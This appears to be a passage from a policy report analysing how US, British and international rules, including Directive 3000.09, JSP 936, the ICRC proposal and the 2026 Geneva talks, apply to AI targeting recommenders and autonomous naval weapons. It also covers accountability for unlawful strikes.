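Much the same applies to software that finds a less harmful weapon. Without it, a supervisor with half a minute to decide might not think of the loitering munition. Once the screen lists that option second, with a much lower harm figure, the supervisor needs a reason to choose something else, and the log will record that the option was displayed. But the duty covers only information that a person could use in the time available, so a harm figure on the fortieth line of a list hardly changes what is feasible.

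A navy that left harm figures off the screen to avoid awkward questions later would have a weak defence, because the duty of precautions includes trying to find out whether civilians are nearby. Showing the figures isn't enough if they are wrong, and an operator can't fulfil the duty to cancel an attack if the order can't reach the weapon. Khachatryan wants militaries to retest such systems after each major update and to guarantee that an operator can override them quickly, even under jamming.

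### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Because the phrase includes commanders, some of the judgment can come well before anyone sees the target, for example when a captain approves a doctrine statement.

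The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an American colonel who had said that the original 2012 version required one. The 2023 version still allows weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. Yet a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* incorrectly cites the directive as support for the idea that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

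Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt, provided they target equipment rather than people. Veto mode therefore doesn't need the senior review when it is used against incoming missiles, but it probably does when used against a suspected minelayer half an hour from the nearest tanker.

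Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, so it matters who has chosen the target. An officer who orders an attack on a particular flotilla has chosen the target, but a weapon ordered to attack any boat of a certain type counts as autonomous because it selects the target itself.

Whether the directive covers software that only recommends depends largely on what system the software is part of. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons and all the related equipment they need. The directive also lists prioritising selected targets and timing the shot among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. It therefore probably covers a recommender inside the frigate's CMS. That recommender would need realistic testing and a display that trained operators can readily understand. The directive might not cover the same program on a planner's computer ashore, because it excludes systems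 that aren't weapon systems. Bondar and Mande of CSIS would remove this difference by treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

Some members of Congress also want to close the gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, expressly including engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that human planners with different expertise check one another, while an AI planner's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects Congress to find it hard to loosen the controls promptly as the software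 improves.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*). In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain.

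### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and, in a report carried by NDTV, quoted a new chapter that predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is close to veto mode, though a person monitoring an action can't necessarily stop it in time. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

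The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the new chapter, which is about the future. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't read the chapter's forecast in context.

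President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" here means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Veto mode could meet that definition, and perhaps so could correcting the software after a bad shot. The memorandum leaves open whether the new directive must keep the phrase about human judgment.

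A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking what the Pentagon would do to limit them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

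There seems to be no public report of a new directive, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have changed the policy without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest public version. Meanwhile, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

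### British policy

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, it does not specify how much involvement is needed. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets.

Al Carns, the armed forces minister, had told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries won't accept the same limits. *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (in.gr, 2026) reports that he also said this was consistent with existing policy. The policy's wording supports that claim, since it never promised a human decision on every target. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*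 (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that by October a new government had "doubled down" on military AI.

Decision support comes under a different document, JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI. It applies to AI throughout British defence, not only to weapons, so it would cover a recommender on a British frigate even in approval mode. It also makes named senior officers responsible for ethical risks. However, the ministry can change this internal policy without a vote in Parliament.

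JSP 936 will have to cover a lot of new software. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Asgard is a programme to help the army find and strike targets faster. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting would lead to more civilian casualties. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objects that the ministry doesn't record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry can't check the software's harm estimates.

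### The Red Cross, the UN and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and limit what other autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long. These limits could allow automatic fire at incoming missiles. But the ICRC has also suggested confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which would be hard to apply in a strait full of merchant ships.

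The ICRC's proposal is about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it doesn't cover recommendations that a human must approve. In separate papers on decision support, the ICRC argues that software should assist human judgment without replacing it.

The UN General Assembly also treats the subjects separately. Its 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain affirms that international law applies throughout the life of such systems. That is broad enough to include a ship's recommender, but it creates no new duty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions don't bind states.

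The Geneva talks could produce binding rules, but they take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

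The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Nakamitsu's description is fair on procedure, because the experts now have an instrument to draft, but the states that opposed binding rules can still block such rules in 2028.

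| Rule or proposal | Status | Does it reach software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy | Probably, inside a weapon system; probably not in a separate planning aid |
| House defence bill | Not yet law | Yes, expressly |
| British policy on weapons | UK policy | Not clearly |
| JSP 936 | UK policy | Yes |
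| ICRC treaty proposal | Proposal | No |
| UN resolution on military AI | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| Geneva talks | Draft due by 2028 | Probably not, since their subject is autonomous weapons |

### For and against a binding standard

The ICRC wants a treaty partly because autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Unlike a bullet, whose path the person firing it can foresee, an autonomous weapon may strike at a time and place that nobody chose. The ICRC also holds that people must never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the American directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but found it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Brazil's ambassador to the talks, Frederico Meyer, warned that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The June memorandum strengthens the case for a treaty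 because it shows how quickly a president can order changes to a national safeguard.

American diplomats have long replied that existing law already governs these weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. The June memorandum likewise presents AI as a way to minimise harm to civilians. Others cite competition, as Carns did. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes the view that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

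A supersonic missile may leave a warship only seconds to respond, which is a decisive objection to any rule that a person must approve every shot. The objection is much weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would restrict most autonomous weapons rather than ban them, and it barely applies when the target is a slow boat.

The argument about adversaries is harder to answer for decision support. Outsiders can count missile launchers, but they can't see whether a supervisor considered a recommendation or just pressed a button, so a government could break a treaty on human judgment without other countries noticing. National rules on testing and record-keeping would be easier to enforce because a navy can inspect its own ships. They would be worth having even if the enemy had none, since a frigate that sinks a neutral tanker by mistake harms its own side too.

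### Can a supplier set limits?

Suppliers can also try to set limits through their contracts. Anthropic provided its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. It then fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

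The June memorandum orders officials to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as applying to companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is narrower, since a contract term forbidding a particular use doesn't by itself let the company switch off the model.

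The government has good reason to refuse a remote off switch controlled by the supplier. No captain could accept a company having that power when missiles are on the way, and voters can't remove a supplier as they can a government. But a supplier may know better than anyone where its model fails. Before setting the mode, a navy should want to hear any warning that the model isn't reliable enough to fire without approval, even if the navy has the final say.

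### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

Suppose the supervisor approves the missile against the minelayer, and it hits a ferry that the harm estimate left out.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if nobody aboard committed a crime. That conduct must still breach the law. An honest and reasonable mistake about the ferry might not be a breach, but failing to check for traffic could violate the duty to take precautions. Many such cases never reach a judgment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, in a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice.

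The supervisor is unlikely to face a war crimes charge for believing a wrong estimate, because such crimes generally require intent or knowledge. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after the crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with war crimes, because investigators found that they hadn't known it was a hospital. A supervisor who could see the ferry beside the target and approved the shot anyway would have a much weaker defence.

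The captain is responsible for any unlawful order, which could include a doctrine statement that the captain knew would match ferries. Under command responsibility, commanders are also responsible for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Command responsibility is hard to apply to software errors because a program can't commit a crime, and if the supervisor made an innocent mistake, there may be no crime for the captain to have prevented.

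The developer is the hardest party for victims to hold liable, at least in American courts. Families of passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. The government can still pursue a developer that broke its contract or concealed a defect.

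The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command. This rightly prevents officers from blaming the software, but it could also put the blame on the person who knew least. If the ferry was missing because an engineer had left an old default in place, the supervisor had perhaps 45 seconds to discover a mistake that others had months to find.

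Khachatryan proposes a tamper-evident record of the software version, sensor data, any warnings, harm estimates and the operator's overrides. Investigators could use it to tell whether the radar had missed the ferry, the display had hidden it or the supervisor had ignored it. Each finding would suggest that a different person was responsible. Without the record, investigators would have to rely on the crew's memory, and in the case of Flight 655 the crew misremembered the aircraft's altitude.
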